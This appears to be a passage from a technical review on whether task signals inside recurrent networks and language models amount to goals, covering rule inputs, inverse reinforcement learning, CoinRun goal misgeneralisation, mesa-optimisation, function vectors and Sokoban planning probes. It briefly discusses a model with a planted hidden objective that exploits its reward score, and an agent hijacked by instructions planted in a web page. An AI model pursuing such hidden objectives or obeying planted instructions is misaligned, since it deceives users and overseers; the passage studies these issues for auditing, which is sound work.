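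Not every pair of tasks shared a motif. For example, one task required an immediate response towards the stimulus, and another required a delayed response away from it. When Driscoll and colleagues changed the rule for one task into the rule for the other, the relevant fixed point jumped and its stability changed. The sharing in other pairs is therefore not just a side effect of training one network on all the tasks.

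A shortage of units does not explain the sharing either. Driscoll and colleagues also trained networks nearly ten times as large, without noise, and these still reused motifs. The researchers suspect the networks' parts reflect the parts of the tasks. This seems likely, but it limits the finding, because the experimenters had built the fifteen tasks from a short list of components.

### Damaging one part

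If the network performs its tasks using motifs, damaging one should affect only the tasks that use it. Driscoll and colleagues tested this in a 128-unit network by setting the output of one cluster of units to zero for whole trials.

One cluster was most active during delayed responses, and removing it hurt performance only on tasks with a delayed response. In MemoryPro, the state still moved to about the right place during the stimulus, but the network did worse because the ring of fixed points barely rotated into the output directions when it was time to respond. Another cluster was active when the network had to reverse a stimulus's direction. Removing it disrupted MemoryAnti but left the fixed points of MemoryPro almost unchanged.

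The lesion results are stronger evidence than the layout of the fixed points alone, because the damage affected the tasks expected under the account. But the clusters match the motifs only loosely. The cut-off between clusters is arbitrary, and two of the six lesions required removing two neighbouring clusters together.

### Learning a task from existing parts

Driscoll and colleagues also trained networks on every task except MemoryAnti, froze all the weights, and then trained one new column of rule weights for the missing task. The networks learned MemoryAnti through this column alone, which holds well under 1% of the weights in a 256-unit network.

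MemoryAnti requires a memory and a reversal, so the researchers then pretrained networks on only two tasks, one with each component. These networks learned MemoryAnti about as quickly and as well as those pretrained on all fourteen other tasks. Networks pretrained on memory but not reversal learned slowly and unreliably. When they succeeded, they reused the old ring for the memory but developed new dynamics for the reversal, even though only the rule column could change. A rule input can therefore do more than select among existing motifs. The method worked least well for two matching tasks, which shared little with the others. The New York group's arithmetic had also failed on matching tasks.

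In these experiments the recurrent weights stay fixed while the rule changes, but a network can also switch tasks by adjusting those weights as it runs. In *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation*, Costacurta, Bhandarkar and colleagues (2024) split the recurrent weights into simple components and had a second, smaller network scale each one up or down during a trial. After training on three tasks, they froze the main network and retrained only the smaller one on a fourth, MemoryAnti. This succeeded more consistently than retraining the input weights of a comparable ordinary network, even though the ordinary network had more weights to retrain.

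Motifs can appear suddenly during training. If the one-unit memory has a recurrent weight w in place of 2, its only fixed point is 0 until w exceeds 1. Then 0 becomes unstable and two attractors appear, so a small change in one weight creates a memory. In *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations*, Hazelden and Shea-Brown (2026) analysed training near such transitions. They found that, under certain conditions, almost all of training's effect passes through one or two directions in the space of network states. Parts of a task that need a change in those directions improve together, while others stall or get worse. They confirmed this in controlled 32-unit networks. In a network learning fifteen tasks, training became unusually sensitive at about the times when the dynamics for MemoryPro changed, which fits the theory but is weaker evidence for it.

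Trained networks do not always need the rule cue. In *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, twenty networks each learned five tasks about choosing between goods. For four of the tasks, the activity that followed the rule cue largely overlapped, and the cue became mostly redundant. The cue remained necessary for the fifth task, in which the network had to remember offers presented one after another. Activity for that task lay in directions almost entirely separate from those of the other four.

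### Instructions in sentences

English instructions contain information about how tasks are related, which one-hot rules lack because each rule is equally different from every other. Yang, Ganichev and colleagues (2018), in *A Dataset and Architecture for Visual Reasoning with a Working Memory*, trained a recurrent system to follow written instructions about sequences of images, and it could perform many new tasks without further training. Riveland and Pouget (2024), in *Natural language instructions induce compositional generalization in networks of neurons*, used sentences instead of rule inputs in a network much like Driscoll's.

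They wrote twenty instructions for each of fifty tasks. A language model, trained beforehand and then frozen, turned each instruction into a list of numbers, and a trained set of weights reduced these to the 64 numbers that the recurrent network received. The researchers trained each network on 45 tasks and tested it on the other five. The results below are for the first attempt at an unseen task, averaged over tasks:

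| Source of the task input | Correct (%) |
| --- | --- |
| One unrelated vector per task | 39 |
| GPT-2 | 57 |
| Word counts | 64 |
| GPT-2, larger version | 68 |
| SBERT | 79 |
| SBERT, larger version | 83 |
| Components of the task, coded by hand | 88 |

The 39% in the top row is not guesswork. Even a network with no information about the new task has learned what all the tasks have in common, such as not responding while the fixation input is on. SBERT is a language model with extra training on how the meanings of whole sentences relate, whereas GPT-2 learned only to predict the next word. That seems to have mattered more than size, as the larger GPT-2 did little better than word counts. (All of these language models are small and old by current standards, so the ranking is no guide to how today's would do.)

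Riveland and Pouget checked in two ways that the best networks were using the instructions. When they gave the networks the instruction for a different unseen task, performance dropped most in the networks that had done best. When they held out several tasks from the same family, leaving fewer similar tasks to learn from, the larger SBERT version's performance fell to 71%. Hand-coded components performed similarly, at 72%.

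They also repeated the New York group's arithmetic for tasks the network had not practised. Combining one-hot rules raised performance from 39% to 60%. Combining the embedded instructions in the same way worked much better, so related sentences seem to provide parts that are easier to recombine.

The hidden states suggest that the network can perform an unseen task by reusing a difference it learned between practised tasks. In one unseen task, it had to choose the weaker of two stimuli in the first channel and ignore the second channel. It had practised choosing the stronger stimulus in either channel, but the weaker one only in the second. With the larger SBERT, the change in hidden state from "stronger" to "weaker" tasks had a similar direction for both channels, and the network got 82% of trials right. With the larger GPT-2, the direction was not consistent, and the network got 6% right.

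Riveland and Pouget tested whether networks encode a distinction along a consistent direction across tasks. They trained a linear decoder to make the distinction in one pair of tasks and tested it on a matching pair. The decoder's success correlated with performance on unseen tasks at r = 0.61, so a consistent direction helps to predict whether a network will generalise, but it accounts for only a little over a third of the variation in performance.

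In a further experiment, a network had to work out an unseen instruction from feedback about its responses. A decoder put this inferred instruction into words, and a second network that read them got 93% of trials right. When the researchers instead copied the 64 numbers that specified the task in the first network straight into the second, it got only 31% right, even though both networks had the same architecture and had learned the same tasks.

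### Monkeys that had to work out the task

In all of these experiments, the researchers normally told the network which task to do. Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, gave two monkeys no such cue. The animals saw a coloured shape and looked towards one of four targets, and they had to work out from their rewards which of three tasks was in force:

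| Task | What to judge | Where to look |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S1 | Shape | Upper left or lower right |
| C1 | Colour | Upper left or lower right |
| C2 | Colour | Upper right or lower left |

C1 combines the judgement from C2 with the responses from S1. The researchers recorded from five brain regions, including the lateral prefrontal cortex (480 neurons), and asked whether the brain combines the judgement and responses in the same way.

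In the prefrontal cortex, a decoder trained to read the colour category in C2 also worked in C1, even though the two tasks required different eye movements. A decoder trained to read the response in S1 also worked in C1. During C1, the colour signal appeared before the response signal and predicted it from trial to trial. The response signal carried over between tasks in all five brain regions, but the colour signal carried over only weakly and late in three of them, and not detectably in the striatum.

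The pair of response directions changed whenever the task did, so the monkeys recognised C2 almost at once. They took much longer to tell S1 from C1. To track what they call the monkey's belief about the task, Tafazoli and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish S1 from C1 using activity from before the stimulus appeared. When C1 followed S1 and then C2, the classifier identified the task as C1 in 42% of cases around trial 40 and in 54% around trial 110. Over the same period, the colour decoder's accuracy rose from 64% to 69%, while the shape decoder's fell from 53% to 49%, which is about chance.

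These changes are small, and the researchers pooled neurons from different recording sessions to measure them. They also did not alter the neural activity to see whether behaviour would change, so the evidence that the task signal controls the colour and shape signals is correlational. It still helps support the idea that shared parts also occur outside artificial networks. The monkeys also had to infer the task and keep track of it, which a network given a rule input does not have to do. Even during C2, the prefrontal cortex carried a trace of whether the previous task had been S1 or C1.

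The signals researchers have found in these networks and animals specify which computation to run, such as judging the colour, reversing the direction, holding the angle or responding now. Tasks that need the same computation often share the part that performs it. Whether such a signal could also count as a goal is a separate question.

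## Is a task instruction inside a network the same thing as a goal?

When the rule input for the MemoryAnti task is on, a network reports the direction opposite to the stimulus. An auditor who asks about a large agent's goals usually wants to know what the agent would try to bring about in untested situations. A rule input doesn't show that, although it would be natural to say that it gives the network a goal.

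People use the word "goal" for at least five things, which call for different tests:

| What "goal" refers to | Example | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training loss or reward | The error that training on MemoryAnti reduces | Read the training code |
| Rule input | The input that is 1 for MemoryAnti and 0 for other tasks | Switch the input and see whether the network performs another task |
| Task state: activity that holds the current task | The signal in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex that differed between S1 and C1 | Copy the activity into a run with another instruction and see whether the task changes |
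| Represented outcome: activity that stands for a result in the world | Activity that stands for a door being open | Probe for it across several ways of opening the door, then change it and see whether the actions change to suit |
| Learned objective: the outcome that behaviour is organised to bring about | Getting doors open, by unfamiliar means if necessary | Make the usual actions fail and see what the system does instead |

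A system can represent an outcome without pursuing it, as Anthropic's planted-objective model did early in its training. It also seems possible for a system to pursue an outcome without representing it. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, cite a study of mice whose brain activity tracked their progress through a task, and argue that an animal need not represent a goal explicitly to reach it.

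### The network that responds in the opposite direction

MemoryAnti clearly has a training loss and a rule input. It is less clear that the network has a separate task state. Driscoll and colleagues left the rule input on throughout each trial, so the network never had to store which task it was doing.

The timing of an edit also matters. In the network that learned both MemoryPro and MemoryAnti, the two tasks share a ring that holds the direction of the response. If the stimulus was at 40 degrees and a researcher changed the rule from MemoryAnti to MemoryPro during the delay, the network would probably still report 220 degrees, because it would already be holding that response and the original rule would have had most of its effect.

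If the researcher instead changes the rule before the stimulus appears, and the network outputs 40, that is good evidence that the rule controls how the network turns a stimulus into a response. But the result would be the same if the network had merely learned two ways of responding, so it is no evidence that the network was pursuing an outcome.

To test whether the network is pursuing an outcome, a researcher could connect its output to a pointer and reverse the wiring, so that a report of 220 degrees moves the pointer to 40. A system that was trying to get the pointer opposite the stimulus would have to notice the error and report 40 instead. The network receives no input about the pointer's position, so it would keep reporting 220. Adding that input would not help unless the network was also trained to use it.

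### A light at the end of a corridor

Now suppose a network can affect what happens to it because it controls an agent in a corridor of nine squares. The agent starts on square 5. At each step, the network receives the positions of the agent and a light, then moves the agent left or right. Reaching the light earns a reward of 1 and ends the trial. In training, the light is always on square 9, at the right-hand end.

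Two reward functions describe this training equally well:

R(light) = 1 if the agent is on the light's square, and 0 otherwise

R(right) = 1 if the agent is on square 9, and 0 otherwise

R(right) and R(light) give the same reward at every step of every training trial. The expected return J is therefore the same under both for any network weights, and so is every weight update. Given the same starting weights and random draws, training on either would produce exactly the same network. The programmer may have had the light in mind, but that did not affect what the network learned.

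Moving the light to square 1 distinguishes the two possibilities. A network that goes right ends on square 9 and gets no reward, while one that goes to the light ends on square 1 and gets a reward of 1.

But one such test does not settle the matter. A network that goes to the light might go to anything bright, which a second lamp would reveal. A network that goes right might not be pursuing an outcome at all, since always outputting "right" earns a perfect score in training. One could test this by blocking the corridor and adding a detour to the right-hand end that begins with a step to the left. A network with a constant output would keep pushing against the barrier, so taking the detour would be some sign of a learned objective. Failure would be harder to interpret, because a network might have the objective but be unable to find the detour.

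When the rewards agree, what the network learns depends on its architecture, starting weights and training method. A constant output is probably easier to learn than a comparison between two positions, because it needs only a suitable bias. An auditor who knew only the reward could not tell which of the two the network had learned.

### Many rewards, one behaviour

The corridor is an instance of a general problem in inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, found that many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal.

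A corridor of three squares is enough to show this. An agent receives a reward of r1, r2 or r3 each time it arrives at the left, middle or right square. It can stay at either end by pushing against the wall, which counts as arriving again. Each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%. An observer sees that the agent always moves right and wants to work out what the agent values.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate a theorem of Ng and Russell's that gives the answer. A policy is optimal if and only if, in every state, taking a different action once and then returning to the policy would not increase the discounted total. For the agent that always moves right, this comes to two conditions:

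r3 ≥ r2

r1 ≤ 0.1 r2 + 0.9 r3

The obvious rewards, (0, 0, 1), satisfy both conditions. So do (0.8, 0, 1), under which the agent values the left-hand end almost as much as the right. From the left-hand square, staying put forever is worth 8 and going right is worth 9, so the agent goes right. The rewards (1, 1, 1) also satisfy both conditions, although they give the agent no reason to prefer any square.

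Watching the same agent in the same corridor for longer doesn't help, because the reward is not identifiable even with perfect information about optimal behaviour, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. Changing the corridor can reveal more. With a wall between the middle and right-hand squares, an agent in the middle with rewards (0.8, 0, 1) will go left and stay there, which reveals that it prefers the left square to the middle one, a preference it had never acted on.

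Amin and Singh call this kind of ambiguity *experimental*, because a new experiment can remove it. The kind they call *representational* always remains, because adding a constant to every reward or multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change what the agent does, and constant rewards are consistent with any behaviour. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can freely choose how actions lead from one state to another needs only a few environments to recover the reward, apart from its representational ambiguity.

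The result is encouraging for auditors in one way, because it means well-chosen tests can be much more useful than many similar ones. But it assumes that the agent acts optimally in every environment. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) list further assumptions in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, such as that the agent observes everything relevant and generalises perfectly to new environments. They consider these further assumptions unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

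### CoinRun

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment very like the corridor one on trained networks. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. In training, a program generated a wide variety of levels, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In the test levels, the coin was in a random place that the agent could reach.

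The trained agents still avoided obstacles in the test levels but generally ignored the coin and went to the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but appears to pursue something other than what it was rewarded for. An agent that had lost its skills would have died or got stuck.

An agent that ignores the coin will often run into it by accident, so the success rate can mislead. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent from a similar experiment got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference might only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

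More varied training largely prevented the problem. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour in the test levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to reach coins anywhere in it. But the developer has to know which two things to separate, and may not think to move the coin until someone points out that it never moves.

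To find out what the agents had learned instead, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. An agent trying to reach the wall should have stopped there, but the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got that far. Its behaviour therefore fits "move right" better than "go to the wall".

The value network, which predicts future reward during training, had instead learned to give its highest values to positions at the wall. The presence of a coin made no discernible difference to these values. An auditor who inferred the agent's objective from them would have wrongly predicted that it would stop at the wall. The values were a real internal signal about an outcome, but they did not control what the agent did.

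These networks were feedforward, with no hidden state carried between steps, so the result doesn't depend on recurrence. It also doesn't require a position that happens to match the reward. In another game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. They seem to have learned to value keys, which had only been a means to a reward.

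### Whether the objective is inside

An agent that moves right might be working out how to reach the right-hand end, or it might have learned a large set of reactions that usually take it there. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for. A bottle cap, for example, is designed to keep water in a bottle but does no optimising itself. The paper reserves the term *optimiser* for a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it.

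If training produces a network that does this, the network is a *mesa-optimiser* and its objective is the *mesa-objective*. The *base objective* is the one that training uses, such as expected return. The *behavioural objective* is what the system's behaviour appears to optimise. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, in the trivial sense that it behaves perfectly like a bottle cap.

The CoinRun experiments show a gap between the base objective and the behavioural objective, but they don't show that the agents had a mesa-objective. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation. Even a network with a plan may not meet Hubinger's definition. In a network that plays Sokoban, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found a plan that guided the network's moves, but they found no representation of each plan's value (*Planning in a recurrent neural network that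 plays Sokoban*, 2024).

The distinction matters because a system that searches can find new ways to achieve its objective when the situation changes, whereas a set of learned reactions may fail. This makes the searching system worse if its objective is wrong. However, Hubinger and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue an objective coherently. An auditor who looked only for explicit search might therefore miss a system that reliably pursued an outcome by other methods. The term *learned objective* is broader than "mesa-objective" and covers both kinds of system, as long as their behaviour adapts to bring the outcome about.

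### Measuring goal-directedness

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to tell a misdirected agent from an incapable one. Take the path τ that a system follows through an environment. One explanation is that the system is an *agent* pursuing some reward R, which might be any of a large set. The probability of the path under this explanation is

p(agent)(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

where η(R) is how likely R was considered beforehand and the sum runs over all the possible rewards. The other explanation is that the system is a *device*, which follows some policy without optimising anything, and a similar sum over policies gives the path's probability in that case. If the agent explanation makes the path more probable, the system counts as goal-directed.

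One test of this measure used a small grid, where the possible rewards were for reaching each of the accessible squares. The measure assigned a probability of 0.9999 of being an agent to a policy that reliably went to the goal, wherever it was. It assigned the same probability to a policy that went to where the goal had been in training, after the goal had moved. A policy that had memorised a single path and failed when it started elsewhere scored 0.07. The measure therefore correctly identified a misdirected system as goal-directed, but it requires a list of possible rewards and becomes impractical to compute in large environments.

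MacDermott and colleagues proposed a similar definition in *Measuring goal-directedness* (2024), which Rajcic and Søgaard discuss in detail. Under this definition, a system's decisions are goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that we can predict them well by assuming they optimise for that outcome. A mouse that always moves towards cheese scores highly for cheese, unlike one that wanders at random.

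A small network trained to answer correctly would also score highly on this measure. For example, the hypothesis that the MemoryAnti network optimises for correct reports predicts its output almost perfectly, so the network would count as strongly directed towards correct reports. This reasonably describes its trained behaviour. But to tell whether the network has a fixed response or an objective that would persist under the reversed wiring, someone would also have to measure it under that wiring.

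Ability complicates the question further, because a system may fail to reach an outcome through lack of skill. According to Arghal and colleagues, Everitt and colleagues (2025) address this by first measuring what a language model can do, then measuring how far it uses those abilities for a task. They found that goal-directedness in this sense differs measurably from performance.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any of these methods measures an objective property. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, one can treat a goal as something an observer attributes to a system because the attribution predicts what the system will do. Several attributions may predict equally well. For example, a mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. One can always make a goal more specific by adding a condition, and there is no general way to tell the more specific version from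 the original. In their view, a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a model fits a system, not something inside the system.

Rajcic and Søgaard also tried to find goals inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that one goal can take so many internal forms that most pairs of goals can't be told apart by examining a network's internals. The experiment is weak evidence for such a general claim. The networks only sorted data points, so they had no outcome in the world to pursue, and the classifiers used only raw weights. Running each network on examples from both tasks might well have shown which one it had learned.

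Their point about specificity is harder to answer, but auditors only need to distinguish between descriptions that predict different behaviour where the difference could do harm. If two systems would behave identically in every possible situation, an auditor has little reason to care that only one of them contains an objective. But auditors can only know that real systems have behaved identically in the situations tested so far. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive theoretical limits on how well past behaviour can predict what an agent will do in a new environment, assuming that a model of the world guides its behaviour. Someone who thinks that goals are only attributions can therefore still have reason to look inside a network, because its internals may help to show which attribution will keep predicting its behaviour correctly.

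### Goals that arrive in a prompt

There is a good argument that task instructions are relevant to an agent's goals. A large agent usually learns what to do, such as fixing a bug or booking a flight, from its prompt. If its immediate goals arrive as instructions, finding the signals that hold those instructions is part of finding its goals. An agent that reads an instruction planted in a web page might start working for whoever wrote the page, and an auditor would want to know that its task had changed.

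*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel and colleagues, 2023) and *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) found such signals in language models by studying how they pick up a task from examples in the prompt. A prompt might contain "walk → walked" and "jump → jumped", followed by "play →". The model's next word should be "played", although no instruction mentions the past tense.

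A researcher extracts a task vector by recording the model's hidden state at the last arrow in the prompt, according to *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025). A function vector comes from a small number of attention heads, the components that move information from one part of the text to another. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) and *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describe how to compute and use one. The researcher averages each head's output at the end of many prompts for the same task, sums the averages over the chosen heads, and adds the result to the model's activations at one layer while it processes an unrelated prompt. The model then performs the task without having seen any examples.

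The added vector changes what the model does, so it passes the test for a task state. Todd and colleagues also found that summing function vectors can, to some extent, produce vectors for more complex tasks, much as the New York group combined rule inputs. In large networks, as in small ones, it therefore seems that a compact signal can select a computation and that these signals can sometimes be combined.

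Later work has narrowed the claim. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested function vectors for 12 tasks in six models. The vectors worked best on tasks the model already did well without them (correlations of 0.72 to 0.87), so they appear to redirect abilities the model already has. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that effective vectors tend to form only at certain points in the text, such as the colon before an answer, so an auditor who looked elsewhere might find nothing. The same study was also unable to make function vectors work in Google's Gemma 3 models. A vector also need not be the only thing that determines the task. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), examples in the prompt and changes to the activations jointly affected the behaviour of a 70-billion-parameter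 model.

Changing a word's tense is also very different from an agent's work. Arghal and colleagues studied a simple task that is closer to that work. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and an instruction to move to the goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 trials.

Then the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of trials, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67% of the time. The prompt gave it no reason to do so. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games, and did not always suppress this association in favour of its assigned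 task. If so, a perfect reading of the instruction would not have explained these moves.

A nonlinear probe that decoded the grid from the model's activations identified about 70% of the squares correctly. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one, which suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate internal map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Some of this agreement could be chance, however, since there are only four possible moves and more than one can be right. The causal evidence is weaker still. Replacing activations at a single layer, at the positions where the probes worked, had no effect on the model's moves. The moves changed only when activations were replaced at every layer at once, and then only at some positions in the text.

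Reading an agent's task state could still be useful, particularly if it showed that the agent had stopped working on the user's task. But a correct reading can fail to reveal the learned objective. If a user asks Anthropic's planted-objective model for a recipe, its task state should correctly indicate that it is writing a recipe, and an ordinary model would be in much the same state. Only the planted-objective model adds chocolate because it predicts a higher score, a tendency it learned in training, before the user's request.

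## What has been read from recurrent networks that learned to plan from reward?

A recurrent network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban is probably the closest thing yet to a small recurrent network with an objective that researchers could try to read. Its training rewarded an outcome that depends on a long series of moves. Researchers can predict its moves dozens of steps ahead from its hidden state, and they have worked out much of how it chooses them. However, a plan is different from an objective, so the evidence for each has to be kept separate.

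### The game and the network

In Sokoban, a player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one bad push can make a level impossible to finish. Most levels in these studies have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of 8×8 squares. Taufeeque and colleagues trained the network used in much of this work. They gave it a reward of −0.1 for every step, +1 for each box pushed onto a target, −1 for each box pushed off one, and +10 for finishing the level. Finishing a level in 30 steps without pushing any box off a target therefore earns 4 + 10 − 3 = 11.

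*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the design. The hidden state of each of the three recurrent layers is made up of 32 *channels*, each a grid with one number for every square of the board. The layers have gates, like the LSTMs that classified reviews, but a square's next values depend mainly on the current values at that square and its eight neighbours. The same weights apply all over the board. The network runs through its three layers three times before every move, for a total of nine layers of computation. Each pass through the layers is called a *tick*.

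The network has 1.29 million parameters, about 18 times as many as Driscoll's 256-unit examples. About 0.8 million of these are in a final stage that turns the last layer's state into a move, so the recurrent part is smaller than the total suggests. Training lasted 2 billion steps on a set of 900,000 levels. It was *model-free*, meaning the network received no simulator of the game and no search procedure, so it must have learned any planning it does.

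Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour alone. They tested whether the network could handle new layouts, learn from few levels, and benefit from extra time. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of unseen levels in the easiest set. A similar arrangement of ordinary LSTMs, without the board-shaped state, solved 74%.

To test the effect of extra time, the researchers made the trained network stand still at the start of a level for up to ten steps while it went on updating its state. These *thinking steps* improved its results on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%, whereas an ordinary LSTM did not improve. A network that had only memorised a reaction to each board should gain nothing from seeing the same board again. But the improvement may not come from planning. Most information crosses this network one square at a time, so the extra steps might only have let it take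 in distant walls and boxes.

### Plans without search

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) define a plan as a sequence of future actions. Search also requires the system to generate several complete or partial plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes and select the one with the highest value. A network could have a plan without searching, for example by starting with a rough route and repairing it with rules of thumb.

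A plan shows an auditor what an agent is about to do. The values that a search assigns to competing plans would be much closer to an objective, because they would show what makes one plan better than another.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used linear probes to look for plans in a network of the same design. For each square, one probe predicted which way a box would next be pushed off that square, or "never" if none would be. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Each probe's input was only the 32 numbers for one square in one layer.

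These probes did far better than probes given the raw board, a needed comparison because a probe might predict an obvious push from the board alone. When drawn on the board, the predictions mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets. They also became more accurate while the agent was forced to stay still for 15 ticks. This is better evidence that the agent uses the extra time to plan than the improvement in its results is.

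Bush and colleagues then tried to change the plan. In levels built with a short route and a long one, they edited the state so that the squares on the short route decoded as "never" and the start of the long route decoded as the way to go. The agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of trials, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% after random edits of similar size. Edits to a box's route worked in 56% to 81% of trials. The advantage was modest in the first layer, where random edits to a box's route worked in 31%.

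### The same probes on hard levels

Handmade levels with two similar routes are an easy place to change a plan. Taufeeque and colleagues ran similar tests on standard levels from the hardest set, where a greedy player gets stuck. They also used a more exact edit. If p is the probe's vector for "push up" and h the state at a square, the probe's score for "up" is p · h. The edit makes the smallest change to h that raises the score to a chosen level α:

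h′ = h + p · max(0, α − p · h) / |p|²

For example, if p = (3, 4) and h = (1, 0.5), the score is 5. To raise it to 30, the edit adds (3, 4) to h, which gives h′ = (4, 4.5), since 3 × 4 + 4 × 4.5 = 30. The edit also sets the scores for the other directions to zero.

The table compares four probes. F1 scores a probe's predictions out of 100, combining the share of its positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The last two columns give the percentage of cases in which an edit changed the agent's behaviour as intended.

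| What the probe predicts | F1 | Average effect (%) | Best-case effect (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direction of the next box push from each square | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction of the agent's next move from each square | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Which target will next receive a box | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The box-direction probe is clearly the best, having predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. For the best-case figure of 82.5%, the researchers tried all three alternative directions for a box and counted a success if any of them worked without an obvious deadlock. This was reasonable because the network often ignored an edit that would have stuck a box against a wall. But it is easier to succeed with three attempts than with one, so 82.5% is a generous measure of control and 49.3% is a stricter one.

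Of the four probes, the next-target probe comes closest to reading what the agent is aiming at, and it did worst on every measure. The network may have no separate signal for its next target and simply follow box paths wherever they end. The edits could also be at fault, because Taufeeque and colleagues changed the state only at the current square of the box, target or agent, which left contradictory information elsewhere on the board.

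In most cases, when the researchers stopped forcing a poor plan on the network, it formed a better one and followed it. This recovery is some evidence of a learned objective, as is taking the detour in the corridor example. The constantly changing layouts are also some evidence, since no fixed sequence of moves would solve them.

### Behaviour that the plan helps to explain

Sometimes the agent walks in a circle without touching a box, although each step reduces its reward by 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues used the box-direction probe to test whether the circling gives the network time to plan. An observer might instead conclude that the network is badly trained, or even that it has learned to value walking.

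The probe's F1 rose by 0.96 points per step during these cycles, compared with 0.60 during other moves at the same stage of a level. Giving the network six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. The researchers also trained new networks that were penalized less for standing still than for walking. These networks replaced many of their circling steps with standing still, while the total steps spent on the two stayed roughly constant. Some cycles may be accidental, but there is good evidence that most serve planning.

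The network's premature pushes could also mislead an observer. On levels that it solved only when given six thinking steps, the network without those steps placed its first box about four steps too early and often blocked the rest. An unfinished plan explains this better than a greedy objective, because the same weights produced more patient behaviour when the network had time to think. An auditor of a larger agent could easily mistake similar behaviour for a sign that the agent values the 1 point for a box more than the 10 for finishing. Here, reading the plan helped to separate the two explanations.

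### Looking for the value of a plan

The network has an output that predicts future reward, as the value networks in earlier sections do. Taufeeque and colleagues used a probe to predict this output from the whole hidden state, with an R² of 97.7% to 99.7%. They suspect that the probe only counted the squares the agent would step on, since the number of steps almost fully determines the reward. Probes applied to single squares were less accurate, and the researchers found no sign that these recovered separate values for competing plans. The benefit of thinking steps also did not correlate with how much work A\*, a standard search algorithm, needed on the same levels.

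They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search by their definition. Bush and colleagues were more inclined to think that it evaluates plans. In their examples, the network seemed to plan an obvious route, detect that it was blocked and replace it with a longer one, or reassign a box to a different target. However, local corrections that each remove an impossible step could produce the same pictures without the network comparing the values of plans.

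### How the network builds its plan

Determining which description is more accurate requires examining the network's weights. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) does this for the network from the 2024 study. It finds that individual channels hold the plan, so the plan can be read without a probe. A high value in a "right" channel at some square means that a box on that square will go right. The paper calls these *path channels* and assigns 59 of the 96 channels to this group, including some for the agent's own path and some that combine directions.

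The network stores near and distant pushes in separate channels. If one box has to go right from a square and another must later go down from the same square, a short-term channel holds the first push and a long-term channel holds the second. When the first push is over, the second moves into the short-term channel. The long-term channels are informative from about 10 to 50 steps ahead.

The plan starts as small fragments, which form when the weights that receive the picture of the board activate path channels next to boxes, targets and the agent. Other weights, the *plan extension kernels*, then lengthen each fragment one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

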